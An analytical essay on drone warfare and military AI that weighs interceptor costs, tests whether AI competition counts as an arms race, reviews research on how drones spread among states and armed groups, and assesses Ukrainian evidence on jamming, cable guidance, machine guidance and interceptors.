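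Even a shot that is worth its price can be a mistake if the missile is scarce. Lockheed Martin made only about 600 of the Patriot's PAC-3 interceptors in 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *$20K Drones Vs. $4M Patriot Missiles*. Gulf states have fired hundreds of Patriots at Iranian drones since the war with Iran began in February 2026, and Bahrain may have used up to 87 per cent of its stock by late March. On 7 November Ukraine stopped only four of 36 ballistic missiles, which President Zelensky blamed on a shortage of Patriot interceptors. Washington has approved the sale of 500 more, but deliveries may not begin until the end of 2030. A Patriot fired at a drone is therefore unavailable to stop a later ballistic missile, and comparing the prices of the drone and the interceptor does not account for this.

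Finally, the ratio leaves out how rich each side is. The Allies could afford to outspend Germany on the V-1 campaign. Delo.ua estimates that defending Ukraine against long-range drones and missiles in 2027 will cost $4.3–5.1 billion if attacks continue at October's rate. About $2 billion of that is for interceptors against ballistic missiles, and cheap drones can reduce only the rest.

### Whether competition in military AI is an arms race

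Scharre, a former American soldier who works at a Washington think tank, argues that military competition in AI is not an arms race. He considers AI a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than like a missile. He also argues that spending on it does not meet the definition published in 1979 by the political scientist Michael Wallace, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more comparable states, caused by their rivalry rather than by domestic politics. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation normal, and growth above 10 per cent, sometimes 20 to 25, a race. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in the 2020 fiscal year, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

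This argument has a gap, because Wallace's test concerns growth and 0.7 per cent is a share. A small item can double every year and remain small for a long time. Scharre's case is stronger if the test covers total military spending, as Wallace's did, since a sum that size can't push a whole defence budget's growth above 10 per cent.

Newer figures change the answer little for AI but more for arms in general. In late 2025 Scharre still put AI at barely 1 per cent of the American defence budget. The Pentagon's 2026 fiscal year request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a little over 1 per cent of the total, but that sum also covers vehicles, so it is not comparable with the 2020 estimate. World military spending rose by 9.4 per cent after inflation in 2024, close to Wallace's threshold, and reached $2.88 trillion in 2025, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs'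 *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. Much of the rise came from the war in Ukraine and European rearmament, so it is weak evidence of a race in AI.

Some critics think spending is the wrong measure. CEPA, another Washington think tank, observes in *AI and Arms Races* that there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement on which ones matter, that careful selection can support any story. The Australian Institute argues that AI-assisted targeting intensifies competition by changing the pace of war, and cites the White House's count of 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that arms race dynamics are "already observable", pointing to an exchange of military knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their assessment is qualitative,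 and they do not apply a spending test.

Much of this dispute is about how to define "arms race". Scharre himself describes the biological sense, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other without either gaining an advantage, and grants that it fits a competition in speed between armies. If an arms race only requires improving weapons faster in response to a rival, drones in Ukraine easily qualify and American and Chinese military AI probably does too, but neither country's AI programme is yet large enough to qualify if the definition requires a surge in budgets.

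Calling a competition an arms race has consequences, because officials who believe they are in a race may skip tests. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that military AI "is going to be a race" and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" between people and machines. Scharre bases his warning on the V-22 Osprey, a crewed aircraft. Under pressure to meet a deadline, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 American servicemembers.

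### Whether arms races cause wars

Wallace also found evidence that arms races lead to war. In 99 serious disputes between states from 1816 to 1965, 23 of the 28 that came with an arms race ended in war, against 3 of the other 71. Critics replied that he had counted each pair of countries in the two world wars separately, so a few wars supplied most of his cases. When Paul Diehl redid the count in 1983 with different rules, only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Later studies with more data mostly find that build-ups make a dispute more likely to turn into war, though the link looks weaker after 1945, when the main rivals had nuclear weapons. None of these studies can fully separate cause from effect, because governments also arm when they already expect to fight.

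## Data on which states and armed groups adopt new weapons

Governments often want a weapon that they can't build, can't afford or don't know how to use, whereas in Richardson's equations each country acquires all the weapons that fear leads it to want. Political scientists have studied these obstacles through case histories and, since armed drones began to spread, through statistics. The data are best for large armed drones, which governments usually buy openly, and worst for autonomy, which depends on software that outsiders can't see.

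### Cost and organisational change

*The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) tests adoption-capacity theory on four innovations. Under the theory, a weapon's cost and the organisational capital it requires affect both how fast it spreads and who gains from it. If a weapon is expensive but fits easily into an existing force, rich states gain most. If it requires new kinds of recruitment, training and command, the richest states often struggle to adopt it because their bureaucracies are rigid, and smaller forces can overtake them.

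Navies that already had battle fleets could adopt the all-big-gun battleship without major reorganisation, but few could afford many of them. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, battleships spread as the book's theory predicts.

Aircraft carriers were expensive and required navies to reorganise, so most naval powers stopped competing, relied on the United States for protection, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten carriers. Horowitz also finds that after the Second World War the ships and the skill to fight with them spread at different rates, so the number of carriers a navy had is a poor guide to whether it could use them in battle.

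Cost was the main barrier to acquiring nuclear weapons, but it has fallen as knowledge has spread and more scientists have gained experience. A state can also pay for a nuclear programme gradually, and even a crude bomb gives it great power. Many states that could afford the bomb have instead relied on American protection and accepted the obligations of an alliance.

Suicide bombing is the opposite case: it costs little but is hard for many groups to adopt. Al-Qaeda took it up, while the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque group ETA did not, although both were experienced and had been successful by their own standards. Horowitz attributes this to older groups having more levels of command at which someone can refuse a new method. Suicide attacks also use up trained members, and a group must find people willing to face certain death.

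Kalyvas and Sánchez-Cuenca explain the same choices by popular support, arguing that a group that depends on public sympathy avoids methods its supporters would find repellent. Horowitz replies that this explanation treats each group in isolation, although groups learn from one another. The two theories make similar predictions for several groups, so those groups can't show which theory is right.

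Organisational capital is also difficult to measure in advance. A researcher who already knows that an army was slow to adopt a weapon can easily find signs of rigidity in it. It also isn't obvious beforehand how much an organisation must change to use a small drone, because a militia can hand one to a few young volunteers, while a large army may have to rewrite its training, supply and airspace rules.

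### What the statistical studies of drones found

In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) built what they describe as the first systematic dataset on the spread of drones and used it to ask whether states acquire drones because they want them or because they can. States with territorial disputes or a terrorist threat were more likely to seek drones. Technological capacity strongly predicted which states obtained the most sophisticated types. Democracies and autocracies were both more likely to develop armed drones than regimes that mix the two. One plausible reason is that democracies want to spare their own soldiers, while autocrats prefer weapons that a few loyal people can control.

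A later study, *Who's prone to drone* (2022), covered only armed drones, year by year from 1994 to 2019. Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann found that regime type made no significant difference until 2010. From 2011, non-democracies were significantly more likely to seek and obtain armed drones, which the researchers attribute to China's entry into the export market. States seeking status were also more likely to pursue armed drones, whatever threats they faced.

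Three countries had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more obtained them from 2011 to 2019, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) in the Foreign Affairs article *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. According to Majalla's reprint of the article, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to acquire armed drones in the later period. Of the 11 countries that bought them from China, nine were non-democratic in the year of their first purchase.

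The United States had limited its own exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 agreement among supplier countries that covers large drones as well as missiles. China is not a formal member. The data include only 21 adopters, though, so a few different purchases would change the estimates noticeably, and the eightfold figure is best read as "many times".

The first statistical study found that mixed regimes lagged behind both democracies and autocracies, while the second found that non-democracies pulled ahead of democracies after 2010. Both findings can be right, because the second study covers a later period, when China's sales had time to accumulate, and classifies regimes differently.

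Gilli and Gilli (2016), in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare*, argue that advanced weapons do not spread easily. Designing and making them takes laboratories, test sites and experience that a country can't get from other industries, and using them takes organisation and infrastructure. They found that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt loitering munitions, surveillance drones and unmanned combat aircraft. In a summary for The Diplomat, *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare*, they concluded that drones were unlikely to encourage wars between countries or redistribute military power.

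Part of the disagreement is about what counts as adoption. Statistical datasets count a government as an adopter even if it buys six Chinese drones and leaves them in a hangar, whereas Gilli and Gilli would say it has hardly begun to adopt them. The two sides agreed more about the consequences. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) also expected that drones would not be decisive in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down.

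These researchers all mainly studied weapons like the American Predator. Goxho (2026) describes the Western idea of drone warfare after 2001 as an aircraft circling for hours over a place with no real air defences before firing a single missile at a chosen person. The drones that dominate the war in Ukraine are small, cheap and expendable, and both sides make millions of them a year.

Gilli and Gilli's first argument no longer holds at the lower end of the market, because armed groups can assemble cheap drones from shop-bought parts without a laboratory, and these drones have proved effective in combat. The argument still fits the upper end. Indonesia spent at least seven years developing its own armed drone, then cancelled the project in September 2022 and bought Turkish drones. Their second argument, about organisation, has held up better, as the experience of both poor buyers and the American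 army suggests.

### The newest counts

Different organisations count different things, so their totals can't be added together. Drone Wars' *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), updated in November, covers only large, reusable armed drones such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, covers sales, leases and gifts of military drones of every size, armed or not. Vision of Humanity's *How Drones Have Shaped the Nature of Conflict* and ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* (2025) count drone users from records of conflict.

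| Measure | Count | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States whose first armed drones came from Turkey | 24 | January 2021 to November 2026 | Drone Wars |
| Transfers of military drones | 633 | 1995 to September 2023 | CNAS |
| States using drones | 16, rising to 40 | 2018 to 2023 | Vision of Humanity |
| Non-state groups with at least one drone attack | 6, rising to 91 | 2018 to 2023 | Vision of Humanity |
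| Non-state groups that used drones in attacks | 469, of which 58 for the first time in 2025 | Five years to late 2025 | ACLED |

The last two rows can't both describe the same kind of group, since 411 of ACLED's groups had attacked with drones before 2025. Part of the gap may arise because one researcher lists small local militias separately and another merges them into a single movement. Both rows still indicate that armed groups have taken up drones much faster than states have.

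Drone attacks are far more concentrated than drone users. ASIS International's *Global Peacefulness Deteriorates* reports that the 2026 Global Peace Index attributes about four in five drone strikes recorded since 2018 to the war between Russia and Ukraine. More than 90 per cent of drone attacks by non-state groups occur in the Middle East and North Africa, according to *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025). Most of the hundreds of groups in ACLED's count must therefore use drones rarely.

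None of these totals shows how many states or groups have weapons that can choose their own targets. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a $300 module that could add machine guidance to an existing drone without creating a new entry in an arms sales register. Loitering munitions are the closest class with a longer record. CNAS dates them to the late 1980s and finds little international interest until Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenian forces in 2020. Lack of demand may therefore explain much of why the Harpy and similar weapons spread slowly.

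### How drones reach new users

Large armed drones have spread mainly through exports. In 2022 six countries acquired military drones for the first time, and all six bought the Turkish TB2. CNAS counts 69 sales of armed drones by Turkey, China and the United States between 2018 and 2023. Turkey accounted for 65 per cent of them and China for 26 per cent. Africa received 33 transfers of military drones of all kinds in the 25 years before 2020 and 51 in the next three years and eight months. Low prices and quick delivery both helped sales. Croatia paid about $95 million for six TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or roughly $16 million per aircraft, and received the first a year after signing.

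Licensed production takes longer to arrange than importing finished drones, but a country that assembles drones learns to repair them and perhaps to modify them. In May 2026 Turkey reported a contract to build a plant in Kazakhstan where the two countries will jointly make Turkey's Anka drone.

States still acquire new weapons by copying captured equipment, as they did in 1915. Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone nearly intact in December 2011, and in February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that Israeli officials described as a copy. American engineers have in turn reverse-engineered Iran's Shahed, whose wreckage is plentiful, to make a one-way attack drone called LUCAS. Its maker, SpektreWorks, won a contract in the summer of 2025, and American forces were using the drone in combat less than a year later.

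Armed groups rely more on commercial parts than states do. In *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups*, a study of Myanmar for the United Nations disarmament research institute, Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo (2026) attribute the rapid spread of drones there to components anyone can buy, publicly available instructions, informal knowledge-sharing networks, and improvised workshops. Export controls designed for missiles do little to restrict any of these.

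Trained people pass on skills that manuals leave out. In Niger, an Islamic State video of a drone attack on Niamey airport showed fighters speaking Kanuri, a language more common around Lake Chad. Ladd Serwat, an analyst at ACLED, thinks this may mean that experienced operators from the movement's West African branch came to help. The language is weak evidence, but that branch had 16 recorded drone incidents since 2024, so it had experience to share.

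States that trust one another can share weapons technology through several channels at once. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iran supplied the Shahed design, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones of that type at Alabuga in Russia. The number who have arrived may differ, but any who return home will know how to mass-produce an attack drone, which North Korea could not easily have learned from a captured one. Lessons from Ukraine also shape the systems that Iran gives to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

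In Sudan's war, the army gets its drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces get theirs through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED analysis in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Drones killed at least 2,670 people there in 2025. Deaths rose by 600 per cent in a year while attacks rose by 81 per cent, so each attack killed nearly four times as many people on average.

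### What has spread from Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine adopted drones guided by a thin optical cable because jamming can't break the link, and by 2026 these drones had reached fighters elsewhere. Hezbollah used them that year, about two years after they became common in Ukraine. In the Colombian city of Popayán, guerrillas attacked a hovering army helicopter with one and missed, according to Grey Dynamics' *Multi-Domain Drone Warfare*. A cable-guided drone from the Ukrainian company SkyFall won the first phase of the Pentagon's Drone Dominance competition with 99.3 points out of 100, more than ten ahead of the runner-up.

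Reported drone attacks by Mexican cartels were already rising steeply before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so the cartels are a poor example of criminals learning from that war, though they are the one usually given. Kempkey and colleagues report 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion for drone training appeared only in July 2025.

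The number of cartel drone attacks is uncertain. Researchers at NCITE, an American centre that studies terrorism, counted 221 weaponised drone incidents by Mexican criminal groups from 2021 to 2025 (Small Wars Journal, 2026), while the other series has 600 for half that period. The two probably differ in what they count as an attack and what they accept as proof of who was responsible. In NCITE's data, 27 of the 221 incidents were fatal, killing 77 people in total.

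Colombia's figures also differ by source, but both sets show an increase. ACLED recorded 38 drone attacks there in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded 61 and 333, according to The Guardian. The number of municipalities affected rose from 12 to 41. Paddy Ginn of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime told Greater Belize Media that criminal groups in the region were moving from experiments to "structured and repeatable operational use".

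Interceptor drones, which Ukraine developed to conserve expensive missiles, are spreading among states that have to defend against Shahed drones. At a demonstration in Poland in November 2025, NATO fired Merops, an American interceptor system already in use in Ukraine. The Pentagon turned down Ukraine's offer of help against Iranian drones, then asked for that help once the war with Iran made the need obvious. Ukrainian interceptors have since gone to states that Iran attacked in 2026.

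### Owning a drone and using it well

Some governments own armed drones that hardly fly. Jordan bought six Chinese CH-4Bs in 2016, was unhappy with them, put them up for sale and has reportedly withdrawn them. Iraq made its first strike with Chinese drones in December 2015, but by 2019 crashes and maintenance problems had left it with one that worked, according to an American military report. Kazakhstan's two Wing Loong drones, bought by 2017, may never have been operational. Drone Wars thinks the government bought them for prestige, which fits the statistical finding about status.

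Countries that order drones can wait more than a year for them. Albania signed a contract for three TB2s in December 2022 and announced their delivery in March 2024, and outside observers first tracked one in flight that September. Malaysia ordered three Ankas in May 2023. Its crews qualified in Turkey in November 2025, and the first drone arrived in April 2026, almost three years after the order.

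Azerbaijan was much faster. It ordered TB2s in June 2020 and was using them in its war with Armenia that autumn. Drone Wars suspects that Turkish contractors flew them, because a few months is too short to train crews from scratch. The Libyan National Army, which controls eastern Libya, is also unlikely to have the expertise to operate the Chinese and Turkish drones at its airbase. Adoption-capacity theory treats organisational capacity as something a force has to build, but a government with money or a generous ally can rely on a supplier for the capacity it lacks, for as long as the supplier is willing.

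A dataset of drone owners would count Burkina Faso as a successful adopter, but neither owning drones nor using them often shows that a state uses them well. Burkina Faso received five TB2 drones in April and May 2022. That August its army admitted that air strikes in the south-east had killed up to 37 civilians, and survivors said drones had carried out the strikes.

### What slows adoption in a rich army

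The United States has not adopted new drones easily, despite having more money for them than any other country and decades of experience using them. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, attributes this to eight overlapping barriers: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industry, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, manufacturers and Ukrainian soldiers for the study.

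The Replicator programme ran into several obstacles to adoption at once. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblade drones costing about $100,000 each, while most of Ukraine's expendable drones cost under $1,000. Hoping to avoid new bureaucracy, officials had given the programme no budget of its own, so it had to use the armed services' money and contracting procedures. A committee of the services chose the aircraft, and separate offices then managed the Switchblade's airframe and warhead. Units received the drones without new doctrine explaining how to use them.

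Culture was the larger problem in the Army's attempt to pair Apache attack helicopters with Shadow surveillance drones. A task force in Iraq had shown from 2006 that such teams were promising. One of its commanders recalled that mission success rose from 80 per cent to as much as 95 per cent when the two worked together. But the pairing that began in 2014 treated the drone as an accessory for helicopter pilots. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that Apaches could, and crews were too busy to manage it. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army kept the programme until 2025 and published papers praising it as late as 2024, months after announcing its end. Steckler's squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the pairing.

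This is close to what Horowitz's theory predicts for an innovation that disrupts careers. Officers who had risen by flying helicopters decided what drones were for. It also resembles the older terrorist groups, whose experience made a new method harder to accept. Steckler chose his examples, several of them from his own branch, so they can't show how common such failures are. Kunertova, in *Embracing Drone Diversity*, a study for King's College London, finds a similar pattern in Western forces generally. They have made modest organisational changes and bought more loitering munitions, but their doctrine has lagged.

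Better officers could not remove the industrial barriers to adopting drones in the United States. Pentagon rules restrict Chinese components, and one manufacturer told Steckler that this makes building drones in America "literally 100 times more expensive." That is a seller's estimate, but the difference in wages is easier to check. A worker at one Ukrainian drone maker earns about $500 a month, while a comparable American earns more than $5,000.

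Training and testing also take time. Operators of the Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling before they fly real missions. The Army's new course on small attack drones lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine has cut its approval process for new unmanned systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, which works for drones cheap enough to throw away if they fail. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its testing office by nearly 74 per cent. This also saves time, but Steckler argues that soldiers won't use complex systems they have no reason to trust. In 2024 the captain of an American warship fighting the Houthis delayed installing an AI-based update for that reason.

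LUCAS, a one-way attack drone, is the main counterexample. SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps 15 employees, got it into combat within a year on a $30 million contract. However, LUCAS requires little of the units that launch it, and nobody's career depends on keeping the aircraft it replaces, so under adoption-capacity theory it should have been among the easiest drones for a large army to adopt. It is still unclear whether SpektreWorks can make it in large numbers.

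Steckler expects a major war to weaken most of these barriers, as it did in Ukraine, where senior commanders at first dismissed both first-person-view drones and cable guidance as too crude. Better machine guidance might also reduce the need for skilled pilots, although Ukraine still trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. Supplies of batteries, rare-earth minerals and simple chips would be harder to secure quickly. Ukraine has tried for years to build drones without Chinese parts and has not fully succeeded.

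## Combat evidence from Ukraine: drones, jamming and machine guidance

Russia and Ukraine have been building drones and countering each other's for longer than the First World War lasted. The war has removed many of the obstacles that slow adoption in the American army, so it is the best available evidence of how drones and countermeasures develop in combat. But almost every figure about the contest comes from one of the two armies or from a company that sells to them.

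The dates in the table are approximate, because a weapon usually reaches a few units months before anyone reports it.

| Step | When | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| Small drones find targets and correct artillery fire | From February 2022 | The need to see past the front line |
| Crews drop grenades from them | By spring 2022 | The wait for artillery to fire |
| First-person-view attack drones in large numbers | 2023 | Moving targets and a shortage of shells |
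| Heavy jamming, then repeated changes of frequency | 2022–23 onwards | Radio-controlled drones |
| Control through a fibre-optic cable | Spring 2024 | Jamming |
| Interceptor drones against observation drones | Summer 2024 | Russian artillery and loitering munitions that relied on those drones |
| Machine guidance on mass-produced drones | 2024–25 | Jamming near the target |
| Interceptor drones against long-range drones | 2025 | Shaheds flying above machine-gun range |
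| Jet-powered attack drones | Early 2025; a main concern by April 2026 | Machine-gun crews and interceptor drones |
| Attack drones with no radio link | Autumn 2025 | Jamming |
| Automated gun turrets | By May 2026 | Cable-guided drones, then jet drones |

### From watching to attacking

In 2022 Ukraine gave infantry companies small drones, many of them bought with public donations, and trained thousands of operators. The crews mostly used Chinese civilian camera drones to find Russian troops and correct artillery fire. Fried writes in *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, a Hudson Institute study, that Russia began with larger military drones in specialised units. Those units had little contact with the battalions at the front, so Russia was slower to act on what its drones saw.

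A drone crew that found a target still had to wait for a gun to fire at it. By the spring of 2022, some crews avoided the wait by dropping grenades from their drones, as Islamic State had done in Mosul five years earlier. But the drone had to hover almost directly above its target, and a falling grenade usually missed anything that moved.

The pilot of a first-person-view drone flies it into the target, so it can follow a moving vehicle. The attack destroys the drone, which was acceptable because the drones were cheap and shells were running short. By Fried's figures, Ukrainian troops received 20,000 drones a month in 2024 and 200,000 a month a year later. According to Ukrainian estimates, drones caused more than 70 per cent of both sides' battlefield losses in 2025.

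### Why jamming works

A radio-controlled drone depends on one signal that carries the pilot's commands to it and another that carries its camera's picture back. A receiver can't pick out either signal when much stronger noise arrives on the same frequency. The power that reaches a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Suppose a pilot 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer 100 metres from it transmit with equal power. The jammer is 100 times closer, so its noise reaches the drone 10,000 times as strong as the pilot's commands. A small transmitter on a lorry can therefore protect the lorry against a pilot with far better equipment.

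Drone crews responded to jamming by changing frequencies, since noise on one frequency has little effect on another. Defenders can build jammers that cover more frequencies, but a transmitter that spreads its power evenly over ten bands puts only a tenth of it into each. Such a jammer may also cut off the defenders' own drones.

Fried estimates that existing drones need new communications, navigation and flight control software every four to six weeks to keep up with jamming. New kinds of control have stayed effective much longer. Cable guidance has been in use since 2024, and no jammer has stopped it.

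### Cable and machine guidance

A cable-guided drone unwinds a thin glass fibre behind it, which carries the commands and the picture as pulses of light. Radio jamming doesn't affect light inside a fibre. The drone also emits no radio signals, so receivers that detect drones by those signals give no warning. Russian forces had such drones by the spring of 2024, and Ukraine copied them.

Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. This figure covers only one force and doesn't measure how often the drones hit. The increase suggests that National Guard units find radio control unreliable, since they use cable despite its drawbacks. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for CSIS, points out that the spool adds weight,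 leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. The fibre can also snag or break.

Pilots are usually 10 to 20 kilometres from their targets, according to Forsal, a Polish business news site. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that in late 2025 Russia began fielding cable drones with a range of up to 50 kilometres and that they were hampering Ukrainian supply lines. Defenders have to destroy the drone, cut the cable or find the pilot.

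Machine guidance removes the need for a link to the pilot only at the end of the flight. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. The software then finds the same object in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it, so jamming that begins after the target is marked comes too late.

The Russian Molniya, a cheap winged attack drone made of foam and plywood, works this way. Bondar explains that its basic software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying whether it is a tank. This keeps the computing simple, but smoke, shadow or another vehicle crossing the picture may mislead the software. The pilot also has to choose the target from outside the jammed area, so the farther the jamming reaches, the smaller the target looks when the pilot selects it.

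More advanced software is trained on images to recognise kinds of object. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones could pick out a particular target, lock on and complete the attack with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Such software can mistake a good dummy tank for a real one, and it can miss a real tank under netting, which may not resemble the training images. Ships towed noisemakers to fool the German homing torpedo of 1943 in a similar way.

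### How often drones hit

Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reports Bondar's March 2025 estimate that machine-guided drones often needed one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. At one drone per attempt, that implies a success rate of 50 to 100 per cent instead of 11 to 13 per cent. Fried gives a success rate of 70 to 80 per cent for drones that combine autonomous navigation with guidance on the final approach.

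These figures may not measure the same thing, because a unit can count every drone it launches or only those that get close enough to lock on to a target. If half the drones get that far and three-quarters of those hit, a unit could report a 75 per cent success rate while launching about 2.7 drones for each hit. Pilots may also save machine-guided drones for clearer targets. No controlled test has compared both types against the same targets under the same jamming, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is more believable that machine guidance raises success rates, because both armies keep adding the software to cheap drones.

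Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow*, an explainer from October 2025, also gives a low estimate, but bases it on production and casualty figures. Each side claims to make several million drones a year, while casualties are far fewer. Even if every casualty came from a separate drone strike, Meduza reasons, probably fewer than 10 per cent of drones hit anything. This is a useful check on the makers' claims, but the true share could be higher, because drones also hit empty vehicles, guns and shelters, and some of the drones made in a year are still in storage at its end.

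### Drones that hunt drones

Ground jammers have little effect on an observation drone flying far behind its own lines. Until the summer of 2024, Russian types such as the Orlan-10, which can stay up for more than 12 hours, watched Ukrainian positions almost undisturbed. That changed when Ukraine began sending the positions of Russian drones from its air-defence radars to pilots of adapted first-person-view drones. The first recorded fight between drones was in October 2022, when an unarmed Ukrainian camera drone brought down a Russian one, according to 19FortyFive's *Drone War in Ukraine*.

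Russian loitering munitions called Lancets relied on the observation drones to find targets. Recorded Lancet strikes fell from 180 in August 2024 to 81 in September, then stayed low. The timing fits the interceptor campaign, but a one-month fall can have other causes, such as a gap in supply. Bondar cites about 400 Lancet launches in September 2025, but launches and recorded strikes are different counts, so it is hard to tell whether strikes recovered.

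Russian crews fitted observation drones with rear-facing cameras so that pilots could see and dodge interceptors. They also put jammers on some drones, though a jammer can interfere with the drone's own link. Russia also built interceptors to counter the heavy Ukrainian drones that bomb at night. Its Rubicon centre, set up in August 2024, specialised in destroying those bombers as well as the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian drone crews depend on.

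The long-range Shahed went through a separate cycle. For a long time it flew no higher than about a kilometre, where crews with truck-mounted machine guns could shoot it down, but it then began to fly higher. The 7th Air Assault Corps' *50% More Shahed Drones Shot Down in the Corps’ Area of Responsibility* (2025) reports that new interceptor drones brought down 9 of the 16 Shaheds destroyed in the corps's sector that September. The numbers are small, but similar reports soon came from elsewhere.

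Russia's first jet-powered drones date from early 2025, before interceptors were destroying many Shaheds. The interceptors therefore probably better explain why Russia expanded its use of jets than why it developed them. By April 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *New record in sky* (2026) was calling jets the main new challenge.

Jet-powered drones can cut the time a mobile gun crew has to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds in extreme cases, according to *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* (Katola, 2026). Speed alone can't explain a tenfold cut, since the jets are only about twice as fast as ordinary Shaheds. At 350 kilometres an hour a jet covers less than 600 metres in six seconds, so the crews in these cases must be seeing the drone very late. Katola compares the jets' flight to that of cruise missiles, which often fly low enough for trees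 and buildings to hide them. By September 2026 Ukraine's new Sting S interceptor had made its first kills against jets, and its makers were moving towards mass production.

### Automated gun turrets

A gun crew with six seconds can hardly find a drone, aim and fire. Software can do most of this faster. A turret developed through Brave1, Ukraine's defence-technology programme, detects a drone, tracks it and calculates where it will be, and the operator presses one button to approve the shot. Fedorov said in May 2026 that the K-2 Brigade had been the first to use the turret in combat and that more than ten units had it. It works against cable-guided drones because gunfire, unlike jamming, does not depend on the drone having a radio link.

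In October 2026 President Zelensky said that at least 12 heavy machine-gun turrets were defending Kyiv against jet drones and that eight more would follow in the surrounding region. The next day an Air Force spokesman said that turrets had begun shooting jet drones down. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer who works in the defence industry, says this is possible because the drones slow down near the target so that their pilot or guidance software can aim. The turrets therefore have to stand close to whatever they protect. Radar tracks the drone while machine vision calculates its path, and the gun fires ahead of it. Neither official is reported as saying how many drones the turrets have destroyed or whether a person approves each shot over Kyiv, as one does with the front-line turret.

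### What the interception figures count

Fedorov said that interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, twice as many as in February. Levytska (2026), in *Interceptor drones destroyed record 33,000 Russian UAVs in March*, lists the types he included, from Shaheds to unarmed decoys and small observation drones. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's "small" air defence downs over 2,100 Russian assets in one month* (2026) reports that a few weeks later the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, gave a figure about a sixteenth of Fedorov's for the short-range defences that include interceptors.

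The two men were probably counting different things. By the minister's figures, Russia launched about 27,000 Shahed-type drones from November to March, or some 5,400 a month. Even if interceptors had destroyed that many in March, about five-sixths of the 33,000 would have to be other types, mostly small drones near the front. Syrskyi's figure looks more like a count of long-range drones, and it fits another claim, that one interceptor model, the P1-Sun, had destroyed more than 3,000 Shahed-type drones in the first four months of the year.

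The figure of 33,000 kills can also be checked against deliveries. *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day* (Hubina, 2026) reports the defence ministry's supply figure for December and January. At 1,500 a day, troops would receive about 46,500 interceptors in a month, and 71 per cent of them would each have to destroy a drone to reach 33,000 kills, an extraordinary result against targets that had begun to dodge. If each kill took two interceptors, troops would have needed more than 2,100 a day. Supply may well have grown that much by March, but nobody outside the ministry has shown that it did.

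The Air Force's claim is more modest. In February 2026 one of its commanders said interceptors accounted for 30 per cent of the Russian drones destroyed (Romanenko 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). In May Fedorov said interceptors' share of the Shaheds shot down had doubled in four months. Ukrinform's *Shahed drone interception rate doubled over past four months* reports this as a doubling of the interception rate, which is impossible because the rate was already above 80 per cent.

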